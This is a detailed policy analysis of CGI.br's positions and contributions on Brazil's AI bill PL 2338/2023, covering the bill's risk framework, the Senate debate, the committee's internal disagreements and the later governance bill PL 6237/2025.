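# CGI.br's positions and contributions on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

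## CGI.br, NIC.br and the design of the Senate bill

PL 2338/2023 is Brazil's main bill to regulate artificial intelligence. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate passed a rewritten version on 10 December 2024. That version went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's progress. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) took part in the debate before the vote and has since published notes and proposed amendments. The committee brings ministries, companies, non-profits and academics together to set guidelines for the internet in Brazil. It has no regulatory power over AI, so it can only advise legislators, and the weight of its advice depends a good deal on who gives it.

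### The committee and its executive arm

A joint ministerial ordinance of 31 May 1995 created CGI.br (Santos, 2019, *CGI.br e a governança da Internet no Brasil*). *Decreto Nº 4.829, de 3 de setembro de 2003* (Presidência da República, 2003) gave it its present form. Under Article 1, the committee sets strategic guidelines for the use and development of the internet, proposes research programmes, recommends technical standards, helps to coordinate proposals for regulating internet activities, and deliberates on questions about internet services that others put to it. None of these functions allows it to issue binding rules on AI or fine companies. The decree does not mention AI, so the committee's standing on the subject rests on the link between AI and the internet.

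CGI.br also has a legal basis in Article 24 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law. The article sets guidelines for public authorities at every level, including promoting the sound management, expansion and use of the internet with CGI.br's participation. Changing it requires an act of Congress, while a president can rewrite the 2003 decree alone.

The decree gives the committee 21 seats. Eight belong to federal bodies: six ministries or offices of ministerial rank (Science and Technology coordinates), the telecoms regulator and the national research council. State science secretaries have one seat, and the science ministry picks one internet expert. Electoral colleges of registered organisations choose the other eleven members:

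- four from business, one each for access and content providers, telecoms infrastructure, the hardware and software industry, and companies that use the internet;
- four from the "third sector", meaning non-profit organisations;
- three from the scientific and technological community.

Members serve unpaid three-year terms and can stand again. The elected members have a majority of one, so they can outvote the rest only if companies, non-profits and scientists all vote the same way. That agreement would be hard to reach on a bill that would put new duties on some of those companies.

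The committee's members meet as a plenary, which must approve a note before it goes out in the committee's name. The decree leaves this procedure to internal rules that the committee sets itself. An approved note is not binding, even on the organisations whose representatives voted for it.

The decree also allowed a non-profit to run Brazil's .br domain names. That non-profit, NIC.br, carries out CGI.br's decisions and houses several research centres. One of them, Cetic.br, runs national surveys on how households, companies and public bodies use digital technology, and some of the questions cover AI. NIC.br also hosts the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory (OBIA), which gathers data and studies on AI in the country. CGI.br can therefore draw on its own figures when it comments on AI.

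CGI.br had helped shape Brazilian digital law before the AI bill. Its ten principles for internet governance, adopted in 2009, influenced the Marco Civil. The general data protection law (LGPD) reserves it a seat on the advisory council to the data protection agency (ANPD), which the AI bill would put in charge.

### What the bill covers

Senator Eduardo Gomes was the bill's rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's version and rules on amendments. The Senate passed, with some late changes, the consolidated text he put forward in *Complementação de Voto* on 3 December 2024. On 5 December, Gomes removed Article 31, on risks from generative AI, and one criterion in Article 15, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The full Senate then adjusted the wording of Article 44 and rejected the remaining amendments.

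Article 4 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, with some degree of autonomy and for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from the data it receives how to produce results. Those results may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence a virtual or physical environment. The definition includes a model that predicts which students will drop out but, because it requires inference, probably excludes a spreadsheet that adds up exam marks by a fixed formula.

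The bill places duties on three kinds of people or organisations, which it collectively calls "AI agents" (the term does not mean autonomous software). A developer builds or commissions a system to sell or use under its own name. A distributor passes it on, and a deployer (*aplicador*) uses it in its own name or for its own benefit.

Article 1 of the bill exempts private, non-economic use by an individual; systems that serve only national defence; the mere storage and transport of data; and research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real conditions.

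### Three levels of risk

Article 13 bans AI uses that the bill classes as excessive risk. Nobody may build or use AI to induce people to behave in ways that damage health, safety or other fundamental rights, or to judge from someone's personality or past whether they are likely to commit a crime. The ban also covers systems meant to help produce or spread child sexual abuse material. Public authorities may not use a universal score, based on social behaviour or personality, to decide access to services in an illegitimate or disproportionate way. The article also bans autonomous weapons, although the exemption for national defence presumably removes much of that ban.

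The bill would also ban live biometric identification at a distance in public places, such as facial recognition by street cameras, with four exceptions that cover much of what police would want it for. Police could use it in a criminal investigation with a judge's prior authorisation, to look for victims and missing people, to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, and to recapture fugitives or enforce warrants.

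High risk comes next, and most of the bill's machinery exists for it. Article 14 lists twelve areas of use:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure;
- student admission and assessment;
- recruitment and the management of workers;
- access to essential services and benefits;
- the ranking of emergency calls;
- the administration of justice;
- autonomous vehicles in public spaces;
- medical diagnosis and procedures;
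- the analysis of crime data by police;
- investigations by administrative authorities;
- biometric recognition of emotions;
- immigration and border control.

Several items carry qualifications. For instance, a medical system counts only where there is a relevant risk to someone's physical or mental integrity. The item on investigations includes predicting offences from personal profiles, which is hard to distinguish from what Article 13 bans.

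A system is not classified as high-risk if it serves as an intermediate technology that does not influence the result, or if it performs a narrow procedural task. Regulators can add new uses to the high-risk list after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis. Gomes defended this open list, arguing that a closed one would become outdated and give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky products were not on it.

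All other systems have no special label, but the general rights and a general duty of security still apply to them. General-purpose and generative models have separate rules. Their developers must assess them for risk in advance and, if a model poses "systemic risk", must also document tests and remaining risks and publish a summary of the training data.

### Two assessments

The bill provides for a preliminary assessment, a short self-assessment before release, to determine a system's risk level. Under Article 12, the agent "may" carry one out but is not required to. An earlier draft made the assessment compulsory. The Senate text treats it as good practice, which can count in the agent's favour when penalties are considered and can earn priority treatment in conformity checks. *Classificação de Riscos* (2025), by the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, quotes the same "may"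 from the Chamber's copy of the bill and proposes a redraft.

The optional wording is hard to reconcile with the provisions around it. Article 12 also lets sector regulators decide when to waive the assessment, and it is unclear what a waiver would mean if the assessment is optional. Slides from a 2025 hearing at the Câmara dos Deputados point to that conflict. Article 25 requires developers of high-risk systems to share their preliminary assessments with the sector regulator. The best reading is probably that developers must share any assessment they have done, and that the regulator can require one if they haven't, since Article 12 also gives it that power. ANPD can also reclassify a system after hearing the agent. Skipping the assessment therefore doesn't change whether a system is high-risk, and the agent may only find out later that it is.

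The algorithmic impact assessment is more extensive and is compulsory for high-risk systems. The developer or deployer who puts the system on the market must carry it out beforehand, in line with its role in the supply chain. The assessment must cover at least the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The developer or deployer must keep it up to date for as long as the system is in use, and must tell the sector regulator immediately about any serious unexpected risk. The conclusions, excluding trade secrets, go into a public database of high-risk AI. A company that must already produce a data protection impact report under the LGPD may do the two together.

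### Rights, and where the duties get lighter

Article 5 gives anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk level, the right to know that they are interacting with AI, the right to privacy and data protection, and the right to freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination, including the correction of biased results. The bill's definition of discrimination includes indirect discrimination. For example, a hiring model that gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks can put women at a disadvantage even if it does not use sex as an input.

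For high-risk systems Article 6 adds three more:

- an explanation of the decision, recommendation or prediction;
- the right to contest it and ask for a review;
- review by a human being, "taking into account" the context, the risk and the state of technology.

Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, had placed contestation and human participation among the rights of everyone affected. The added rights are also weaker than a list of them suggests. Explanations must respect trade secrets. The separate duty to have people supervise a high-risk system does not apply where supervision is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the agent must then find an effective alternative.

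The bill provides lighter treatment for small firms and research in several places. Regulators are to write simplified regimes for open standards and formats (unless they are high-risk), for innovation and scientific research, and for projects in the public interest. ANPD would set a simpler procedure for explanations that takes firm size into account, and Article 7 names micro-enterprises, small companies and startups. Sector regulators can relax the governance duties and the impact assessment. How much these provisions would reduce a startup's obligations depends almost entirely on regulations that do not exist yet.

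### Who enforces it

The bill creates a National System for AI Regulation and Governance, the SIA. ANPD coordinates it. The other members are the regulators of individual sectors and two further bodies: a permanent council for regulatory cooperation and a committee of experts and scientists. (The council's Portuguese acronym is CRIA, which the federal government's later companion bill, PL 6237/2025, uses for a different body.)

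ANPD issues binding general rules, for example on how to carry out an impact assessment or report a serious incident. Sector regulators write specific rules for their own markets, carry out inspections and impose penalties. They are not subordinate to ANPD. Where an economic activity has no regulator, ANPD takes on these tasks as "residual regulator". The roles overlap in Article 25, which has both ANPD and the sector regulators set criteria for impact assessments. The legal opinion in Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) also examines whether ANPD's residual role conflicts with its power to set parameters for the other regulators.

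Article 45 does not name CGI.br as a member of the SIA. When a senator proposed adding three representatives of business confederations, Gomes refused on the ground that the SIA exists to coordinate public bodies and is not a forum for representing different sectors of society, as CGI.br more or less is.

Article 50 sets administrative penalties ranging from a warning to suspension of the system, with fines of up to R$50 million per infringement, and for companies up to 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil. Victims can also sue for damages under existing consumer and civil law. The judge must shift the burden of proof to the other side if the victim is poorly placed to prove the case, or if the way the system works would make proof excessively hard.

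### A job-screening tool, from release to rejection

If a software company builds a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs, and a retail chain uses it to decide whom to interview, the software company is the developer and the chain is the deployer. The tool is AI because it infers a ranking from data, and it is high-risk because Article 14 lists the recruitment, screening and filtering of candidates.

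The developer might dispute that. If the tool only converted CVs to a common format, the developer could petition the regulator for the exception for narrow procedural tasks, and would have to include a preliminary assessment. A tool that ranks people is unlikely to qualify. It therefore needs an impact assessment before release, which should examine whether the ranking disadvantages some groups and what the company has done about it. The developer also has to test the tool, keep records and give the chain enough information to interpret the results. The chain must document its own tests, check for discriminatory outcomes and record how much human supervision there was. If the chain had used software meant for scoring sales leads to assess job applicants, it would itself count as a developer, because it would have changed the system's purpose.

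When an applicant sends in her CV, the chain has to tell her, with a standard icon or symbol, that AI is involved. If the tool ranks her low and she is rejected, she can ask why, and she is entitled to a free answer in plain language within a reasonable time. An answer such as "the ranking gave most weight to recent retail experience, and your CV shows none since 2019" might meet the standard of "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information, but "the system gave you a low score" probably would not. She could then contest the result, perhaps because the tool had misread a date, and ask for a person to review it. The LGPD already lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. The bill would add a human reviewer and extend the right to recommendations, so the right to review would apply even if a manager had made the final decision to reject her.

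It may be unclear whether the applicant should ask the chain, which knows what job it was filling, or the developer, which knows how the ranking works. Article 9 requires the agents to publish the procedure, and Article 10 leaves it to ANPD, in cooperation with the sector regulators, to set guidelines on how people exercise their rights against each agent.

If nobody answers, she can go to court, alone or as part of a collective action, or complain to the regulator. Retail has no obvious sector regulator, so her complaint would probably go to ANPD in its residual role. If she had applied to a bank, the complaint might go to the central bank instead, but the Senate text leaves open whether the central bank's supervision of banks extends to how they screen job applicants.

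## The Senate debate and CGI.br's part in it, 2022 to December 2024

PL 2338/2023 grew out of PL 21/2020, a much lighter bill introduced by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, which was a short text of general principles. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in September 2021 under an urgency procedure. *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (García and Venturini, 2024) reports that no other AI bill in the region had got past the committee stage. Civil society groups complained that the procedure left little room for public comment, and both they and academics criticised the bill's content. The Senate already had two similar bills, so Pacheco, then its president, set up a commission of jurists to write one text to replace all three.

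### The jurists' commission

The commission worked from February to December 2022, with the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva as chair and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes as rapporteur. In February, before the commission had heard anyone, more than 50 civil society organisations wrote to Pacheco to object that it had no Black or Indigenous members. Reports at the time described the public hearings as a response to that criticism. IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022) reports 60 speakers over four sessions.

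Cueva opened the first hearing by asking whether a law needed to define AI at all. He also asked what it should regulate: the technology from its conception, its uses, or the risks that automated decisions pose to individuals. The answers differed, according to the official transcript, Senado Federal's *Reunião 28/04/2022* (2022). Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, wanted the law to list specific techniques and to grade uses on a scale from prohibited to encouraged. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist, compared AI that can harm people to medicines, which companies can't release without meeting a regulator's standards, but he was worried by how fast Brazil was moving.

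Brasscom, a technology industry association that had already spoken at the hearings, also sent the commission a paper, *Considerações sobre Inteligência Artificial*. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), a campaign coalition that then had 51 member organisations, sent a contribution too.

The jurists' draft became Pacheco's bill in May 2023. Mendes later told a Senate hearing that it combined a rights-based model with a risk-based one. Another of the jurists, Fabricio da Mota Alves, told the same hearing that the bill was an improved version of PL 21/2020, not a rival to it. He added that the need to regulate AI was no longer in dispute, according to Senado Federal's *Reunião 17/10/2023* (2023). That was probably true, but the debate was now about how strict the law should be.

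### The CTIA hearings and a year of delay

The Senate created the CTIA, its temporary committee on AI, in August 2023 and gave it 120 days. It took about 16 months.

The data protection agency, ANPD, asked at the autumn hearings to be the regulator. Its director Miriam Wimmer proposed a central authority that would interpret the law, a permanent forum where it would meet the sector regulators, and an advisory council through which society could take part. Senado Federal's *Reunião 24/10/2023* (2023) also records Wimmer's warning that ANPD would need the same independence as other regulatory agencies. The Senate text follows much of this plan, but the idea of representing society was less successful, since Gomes, the rapporteur, later refused seats to business confederations.

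Industry mostly wanted lighter duties. In a November note, the software association ABES (2023) warned that the bill's liability rules and penalties would be among the strictest in the world and would drive research away. By contrast, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) supported regulation and argued that AI would entrench existing discrimination without transparency and diversity in how companies design it. At an October hearing, the computer scientist Nina da Hora said the claim that regulation would paralyse Brazilian science was disinformation.

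Gomes published a provisional substitute (a full replacement text) on 24 April 2024 and took comments for two weeks, receiving more than 2,000 pages. The consumer group Idec (2024) sent its contribution on the last day. The Senate had still not published the comments by 17 May, when ITS Rio demanded their release in its *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024).

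Gomes delivered a favourable report in June, and the CTIA held further hearings in early July, including one on risk categories and the preliminary assessment (Senado Federal's *Resultado da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) gives the agenda). The lawyers' institute IAB objected to a version dated 4 July, arguing that the law should regulate uses of the technology through general principles. The bill was on the CTIA's voting agenda for 9 July, but the vote was postponed twice. Brasil de Fato blamed the delays on lobbying by technology companies and the industry confederation CNI, and on resistance from the right and far right. It also reported that senators and ministries were negotiating a new version. Google and Meta were among the platforms that opposed the bill.

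Gomes presented that new version on 28 November. The committee was due to vote on 3 December, but both opposition and government members objected, and he gave them 48 hours to respond, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*. On 5 December, after final cuts and a deal between the parties, the CTIA approved the text by a symbolic vote, in which individual votes are not counted. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that senators had by then proposed nearly 200 amendments. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December under an urgency procedure.

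### Who spoke for CGI.br

People with ties to CGI.br took part in this debate from the beginning, but mostly in a personal capacity or for other organisations. García and Venturini note that current and past members of the committee spoke at the jurists' hearings as experts. Almeida, for example, introduced himself in 2022 as a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais. By July 2024 he held the Oscar Sala chair, which NIC.br and the University of São Paulo run under a joint agreement, but his 2022 testimony should not be read as NIC.br's view.

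Diogo Cortiz's remarks to the CTIA on 19 October 2023 should also be treated with care as evidence of CGI.br's position. The chair introduced him as a graduate programme coordinator at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, and he mentioned CGI.br only as the organiser of a forum for Portuguese-speaking countries where he had moderated the AI panel. He mainly criticised Brazil's national AI strategy, calling it "totally insufficient" because it had no budget or clear targets and never mentioned the Portuguese language. He wanted better Portuguese datasets because models trained mostly on English handle local language and culture less well. He spoke only briefly about the law itself, telling senators that companies disclose too little about their training data and that transparency should be the first step in any regulation, according to Senado Federal's *Reunião 19/10/2023* (2023).

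Marcos Ferrari, who held a business seat on CGI.br, had more direct access. He told its plenary in July 2024 that he had followed the bill through two telecoms industry bodies, Conexis and Telebrasil, and had spoken with Gomes several times. He was acting for the industry in those conversations.

No formal submission from CGI.br or NIC.br to the jurists or the CTIA has been found, nor has any speaker who appeared on CGI.br's behalf. A submission could be among the 2,000 pages of comments from spring 2024, but that seems unlikely because CGI.br was still discussing in July whether and how to take a position. The first known note on the bill in CGI.br's name dates from November 2025, eleven months after the Senate vote.

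### The July 2024 briefing

On 26 July 2024 Ramon Costa, a technical adviser to the committee, briefed the plenary on the bill. His slides, CGI.br's *PL 2338/2023*, set out the main disputes:

- whether the law should rest on principles or on levels of risk;
- the absence of credit scoring from the high-risk list;
- facial recognition, which the draft allowed for public security and criminal justice;
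- the classification of autonomous weapons as an excessive risk;
- workers' rights, and authors' rights to payment;
- the right to human review.

They also mentioned vulnerable groups, impact assessments and the overlap with data protection law.

Costa then argued that CGI.br should treat AI as a priority. The committee and NIC.br already had the AI observatory OBIA and, with the São Paulo research foundation FAPESP, supported ten applied AI research centres. They had experience in data protection and had contributed to the Marco Civil and the LGPD. Costa also argued that a dispute involving so many sectors suited a committee made up of those sectors.

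The plenary had accepted the conclusion earlier in the day, when it approved a list of seven priority themes that included AI. CGI.br (2024) formalised the list in Resolution 2024/049, which covers 2024 to 2027 and can be revised each year. The resolution describes AI as systems that produce results from a large volume of data, and it includes regulation within the theme. It commits CGI.br to studies and debates on AI but doesn't mention PL 2338.

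The discussion after the briefing revealed disagreement over who should be responsible for harm, which would make a shared position hard to reach. Demi Getschko, the president of NIC.br, thought that responsibility should fall on whoever uses a technology to cause harm, because making developers liable could discourage research. Henrique Faulhaber, from the business sector, agreed that the law should regulate uses. He noted that much of the technology comes from abroad and that the plan for a central body alongside the sector agencies was contentious. Rafael Evangelista, from the scientific community, replied that the word "user" was misleading. He said that a company that buys a foreign system and applies it in Brazil is also a user and should answer for the results. Otherwise, he argued, the weakest people in the chain would be blamed, as often happens with digital platforms.

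Renata Mielli, the committee's coordinator, proposed that CGI.br suggest improvements to the bill rather than simply support or oppose it. She thought its definition of AI was a problem and that it should distribute responsibility better across a system's life cycle. Bia Barbosa, from the third sector, suggested that the committee comment only where the text clearly violated CGI.br's internet governance principles, since the vote might be soon and opinions were so far apart. Cristiano Flores, from business, warned the others not to count on the vote being delayed until November.

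CGI.br's minutes record no position on the bill (CGI.br, 2024). The members asked the advisers to map the controversies in more detail and agreed to convene the committee's AI working group. When Ferrari suggested a meeting with Gomes, Mielli replied that the group would first need at least a minimal position to take to him.

That same day, the plenary had adopted a rule that made such a position harder to reach. Under the rule, a proposal had consensus only if a majority in every sector supported it. Business has four seats, so with all four members present, two could prevent consensus by withholding their support. The committee's internal rules allowed decisions by simple majority, but Mielli said the committee rarely made them that way.

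Four months later, on 22 November, CGI.br (2024) re-created the AI working group through Resolution 2024/052. All four business members joined it, along with two from the third sector, two from government and Getschko, but none of the three elected scientists. The CTIA approved the bill 13 days later. That left even a quick group little time to agree on a text, get plenary approval and present it to senators.

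### How the December text settled the disputes

The Senate chose a model based on risks over one based on principles. This was probably the least surprising result, since Faulhaber himself had told the plenary that few people objected to regulating by risk, as opposed to how strictly the bill did it. The Senate text also partly addresses the concerns of both Getschko and Evangelista. It exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, which protects much development work, and it places duties on the deployer, which would include a company that buys a foreign system. Developers still have duties once they release a product.

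Pacheco's bill had listed the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high risk. The text that Costa described in July left it out, and Article 14 of the Senate text doesn't name it either, so civil society groups failed to keep it on the list, at least for now. A regulator might argue that some loans count as access to an essential service, or add credit scoring to the list later, but a bank would not have to assume that the regulator will do either.

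In July, Mielli had complained about people who thought the bill banned facial recognition. The Senate text comes closer to a ban than critics of the technology feared, but police could use its exceptions more easily than those in Pacheco's bill, which required both a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation. The Senate text authorises the exceptions itself, so no further law would be needed. Mendes had told the CTIA in 2023 that, by one researcher's count, 90% of people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition were Black. The December compromise leaves that concern largely unresolved.

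**Autonomous weapons.** These stayed on the list of excessive risks, subject to the bill's exemption for national defence.

**Workers' and authors' rights.** The Senate text protects authors more than workers. Developers must disclose which protected works they used to train a commercial system, and rights holders can refuse such use or claim payment for it, with exceptions for research and some other non-commercial purposes. Flores had asked CGI.br to look at this question. Workers benefit because the text classifies AI systems used in recruitment and staff management as high-risk. Broader protection, such as measures against job losses, depends on guidelines that regulators would write with the labour ministry.

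The July draft still gave everyone affected by AI a right to human participation, whatever the system's level of risk, though it qualified that right by context and the state of technology. The Senate's December text offers human review only for high-risk systems, with similar qualifications. People harmed by other systems, possibly including credit scoring, therefore lost the proposed right.

The July draft said that developers and deployers "must" carry out a preliminary assessment of a system's risk before putting it on the market or using it. Costa's slides did not list this among the controversies, perhaps because the draft was clear. The Senate text changed "must" to "may". This matters because the July draft made an algorithmic impact assessment compulsory whenever the preliminary assessment found a high risk. The Senate text kept the duty to carry out an impact assessment but made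 the preliminary assessment that triggers it optional.

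## CGI.br's support for the bill and its case on the regulator, November 2025 to January 2026

In 2025 a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies took up the bill, with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. He had not yet published his replacement text when CGI.br's plenary met on 14 November, so CGI.br could comment only on the Senate text, which its members expected to change.

### Support for regulation, but not for the Senate text

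CGI.br's plenary approved a short statement of principles, *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial* (2025). In it, the committee supports regulating AI in Brazil and calls PL 2338 a "starting point" for doing so. It warns that the bill needs improvements and doesn't ask Congress to pass the Senate text. It also promises to comment again once the rapporteur's version is out.

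CGI.br was firmest about the risk categories. It wanted Congress to keep and strengthen them, along with the duties attached to them and the rules on transparency and explanation. It argued that AI systems are not neutral, because people make them, and that transparency helps to reveal bias. For example, a lender that can't find out why a model turns down applicants from certain neighbourhoods can't easily tell whether the model is discriminating against them. CGI.br did not say which categories or duties needed strengthening, or mention that the Senate had made the preliminary assessment optional.

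It also asked for "proportional and asymmetric" regulation, in which duties vary with the size, capacity and impact of each developer, distributor or deployer. Its main concern was small firms, research institutions and new Brazilian companies. CGI.br did not say which criterion should prevail when size and impact conflict, as they might for a startup with five employees that sells hospitals a system for deciding which patients to treat first.

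CGI.br welcomed the bill's measures to promote Brazilian AI, such as environments for testing new technology and public purchasing of national systems. It wanted innovation to serve the public interest and national sovereignty. It also asked that regulation take account of the environmental and climate risks of building and running data centres, but proposed no specific measure.

### The debate behind the note

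The plenary had discussed an earlier draft in September and planned to finish it by email, but the Chamber moved ahead with the bill first. Ramon Costa, the technical adviser, said that he and his colleagues had deliberately kept the new draft short and limited it to points on which the AI working group agreed. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 14 de novembro de 2025* (2025) shows that the members still disagreed about how the bill would affect innovation.

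Bianca Kremer, from the third sector, defended the risk-based model as the centre of the bill and as an alternative to the earlier bill's reliance on general principles. She thought the model had been well received in public debate, and she wanted the note to mention that it matched international standards. The final text claims, probably too strongly, that the bill follows the position of most foreign countries and international organisations. Two months later, another third-sector member, Percival Henriques, praised the bill as a third way, different from both the American and Chinese approaches.

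Alexandre Freire, who represents the telecoms regulator Anatel, agreed that the law should protect rights and be based on risk, but he worried that the amount of detail in the bill could drive away investment and make the technology sector less dynamic. Cristiane Rauen, from the industry ministry, shared part of this concern. She said that Brazil has a weak position in the global AI industry and that heavy duties before an AI system's release could raise barriers for Brazilian companies in particular.

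Renata Mielli, representing the science ministry, replied that the government supported the bill and saw nothing in it that would prevent innovation. She argued that clear rules give investors legal certainty, that sector agencies can avoid disproportionate remedies, and that the national AI plan includes an expected R$23 billion in public and private investment. The investment figure doesn't really answer Freire. Such investment might offset the cost of complying with the law, but it doesn't show how high that cost would be. However, the minutes record no evidence from Freire that the bill would deter investors. Rafael Evangelista, from the scientific community, rejected the idea of a simple trade-off, arguing that regulation also steers what kind of technology a country develops.

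Mielli chaired the discussion while speaking for a ministry that wanted the bill passed. The 2003 decree makes such a conflict likely because it has the science ministry coordinate CGI.br. The minutes suggest, however, that the note does not simply repeat the government's position. Mielli proposed wording to make clear that CGI.br was backing the regulation of AI and not PL 2338 as such, and the published note is noticeably less enthusiastic than her own remarks.

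Henrique Faulhaber, from the business sector, had pushed for that distance. He considered the Senate text problematic and suggested that CGI.br either add a caveat or wait for the new version. His agreement mattered because the consensus rule of July 2024 required majority support from business as well. CGI.br added the caveat. Faulhaber also asked that the point about risk categories suggest control only over the use of high-risk systems, not over their development. The published wording does not address this, but the duties that CGI.br wants to keep include some on developers.

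### ANPD as coordinator

CGI.br welcomed the Senate's choice of the data protection agency, ANPD, to coordinate the SIA. ANPD had sought the role after Gomes's April 2024 draft left the executive to choose the coordinating authority. ANPD (2024) argued that AI needed a central body to align the rules of regulators such as Anatel and the Central Bank, and that its own mandate made it the best candidate.

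The Senate agreed, but the Chamber's hearings reopened the question. In *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) list among the unsettled choices whether to create a new regulator or strengthen ANPD and Anatel. They also found that 57% of the speakers at the governance hearing came from government bodies and none came from universities. Another proposal was for SIA members to elect one of themselves as coordinator every two years.

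CGI.br's one stated reason for preferring ANPD was that the role fits ANPD's existing work on the general data protection law and on the ECA Digital, a 2025 law that protects children online. This is a good argument for systems that process personal data, such as those that screen job applicants, but a weaker one for systems that don't, such as those that detect cracks in dams.

The usual response to doubts about ANPD's expertise is that it wouldn't need to understand specialized subjects such as dams. Palma (2025), in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, argues that no single agency could have the expertise or the budget to regulate every use of AI, and that companies could more easily capture a "super agency". She therefore supports the Senate's version, in which ANPD sets general rules and sector regulators set specific ones.

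CGI.br recommended that the SIA respect the sector regulators' legal powers and involve them in rule-making without reducing those powers. Freire wrote this part of the note. He had asked for a firmer verb than the one in the draft, so that ANPD would have to observe the other regulators' powers, and Mielli invited him to send his own wording. His clause is consistent with the Senate text, but Freire represented Anatel, one of the sector regulators, and he told the plenary that the agency had an interest in the subject.

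Under this arrangement, a telecoms company that used AI to detect fraudulent accounts would follow ANPD's general rules, such as those on reporting serious incidents, while Anatel would write any rules specific to telecoms, inspect the company and impose penalties. A chain of shops using the same software would probably deal with ANPD for everything. CGI.br accepted this residual role for ANPD and asked that companies in unregulated sectors get proportionate rules suited to what they do, presumably so that ANPD would not apply one standard set to all of them.

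CGI.br did not say how regulators should settle disagreements. Palma points out that the Senate text sometimes gives ANPD and the sector regulators the same power to make rules, for example on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a regulator can suspend some of its rules. A company could then choose the regulator with the easier terms. Palma suggests a shared agenda for new rules, joint decisions and a formal way to resolve conflicts. CGI.br asked only for institutional coordination and "harmonised" participation, which doesn't help much if Anatel and ANPD both claim the same case.

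### A council of ministries above the regulator

On 8 December 2025, 24 days after CGI.br's note, the federal government introduced PL 6237/2025, its own bill on the institutions that would govern AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* (2025) records the introduction, and *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025) reproduces the bill's full text with the ministers' explanation.

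The government had a legal reason to act, because Brazil's constitution reserves to the president the right to propose laws that create or reorganise federal executive bodies. If a member of Congress proposes such a law, it has a "defect of initiative" (*vício de iniciativa*), and the courts can strike it down even after the president has signed it. PL 2338 was at risk because a senator introduced it and it gives new functions to ANPD and other federal bodies. The ministers wrote that it was "necessary and opportune" for the executive to propose how it should organise itself.

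That explains why the president had to send a bill, but the government could still have copied the Senate's structure. PL 6237 instead changes who is in charge by putting a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) at the top, made up of the heads of ANPD and of up to five ministries, which the bill doesn't name.

ANPD would keep much of its role. It would still issue binding general rules, and as residual regulator it would have full powers over AI in "economic and social" activities that have no regulator of their own. The Senate text refers only to economic activities. But the council would approve strategic guidelines for ANPD and the sector regulators to implement. The council could also require them to consider updating the high-risk list, though they would make the decision. Regulators would have to follow the council's guidelines when deciding which companies to exempt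 from certain duties.

This arrangement has some merit. The council would set guidelines for coordinating the sector regulators, so it could step in when two of them claimed the same case. It would also link regulation with industrial policy, which Rauen and others in CGI.br wanted. The main objection concerns the independence that ANPD told senators in 2023 it would need. Under PL 6237, the agency's head could sit with five ministers who approve the guidelines the agency must implement. How much this matters depends on how binding the guidelines are. Palma had recommended treating "guidelines" in PL 2338 as advice without legal force, but PL 6237 does not make clear whether its own guidelines are binding.

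In a technical note approved on 23 January 2026, CGI.br (2026) compared the two bills and observed that one makes ANPD the highest authority, while the other gives that role to the ministerial council. It welcomed both arrangements as diverse and collaborative without saying which it preferred, although it had praised the choice of ANPD as coordinator only ten weeks earlier. A clear preference would have been awkward for a committee that the science ministry coordinates and on which several ministries have seats. Still, CGI.br gave legislators no advice on what was probably the most important difference between the two bills.

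### The case for a seat on CRIA

Most of the technical note is an argument for giving CGI.br a seat on CRIA, one of two advisory committees in PL 6237. CRIA would represent civil society and business, "especially" organisations that adopt AI and people affected by it. The other committee, CECIA, would consist of experts independent of the regulated sectors. CGI.br treats CRIA as the counterpart of the council with the same acronym in the Senate text, although Gomes had kept business confederations out of that system.

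PL 6237 gives the advisory committees five tasks, and CGI.br compared its own work with each of them. Its work matches three of the tasks most closely. CRIA would provide information for AI policy, which NIC.br already collects through Cetic.br's surveys and OBIA, the AI observatory that is part of the national AI plan. CRIA would hold meetings and debates, and CGI.br runs a seminar on AI and an annual internet forum that draws thousands of people. CRIA would also spread knowledge about AI, which CGI.br and NIC.br now cover in their internet governance courses.

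The other two tasks are to suggest actions to the rest of the SIA and to give it technical and scientific advice. For these, CGI.br relied on its contributions to the Marco Civil, the data protection law and the ECA Digital. Those contributions show that it can advise on digital law, but its formal mandate is still to set guidelines for the internet. CGI.br tried to connect that mandate to AI by arguing that AI depends on the internet for training data and for reaching users. That is true, but banking and journalism also depend on the internet. The note also describes CGI.br's work running the .br domain and allocating internet addresses, which has little bearing on questions such as whether a hospital should trust a diagnostic model.

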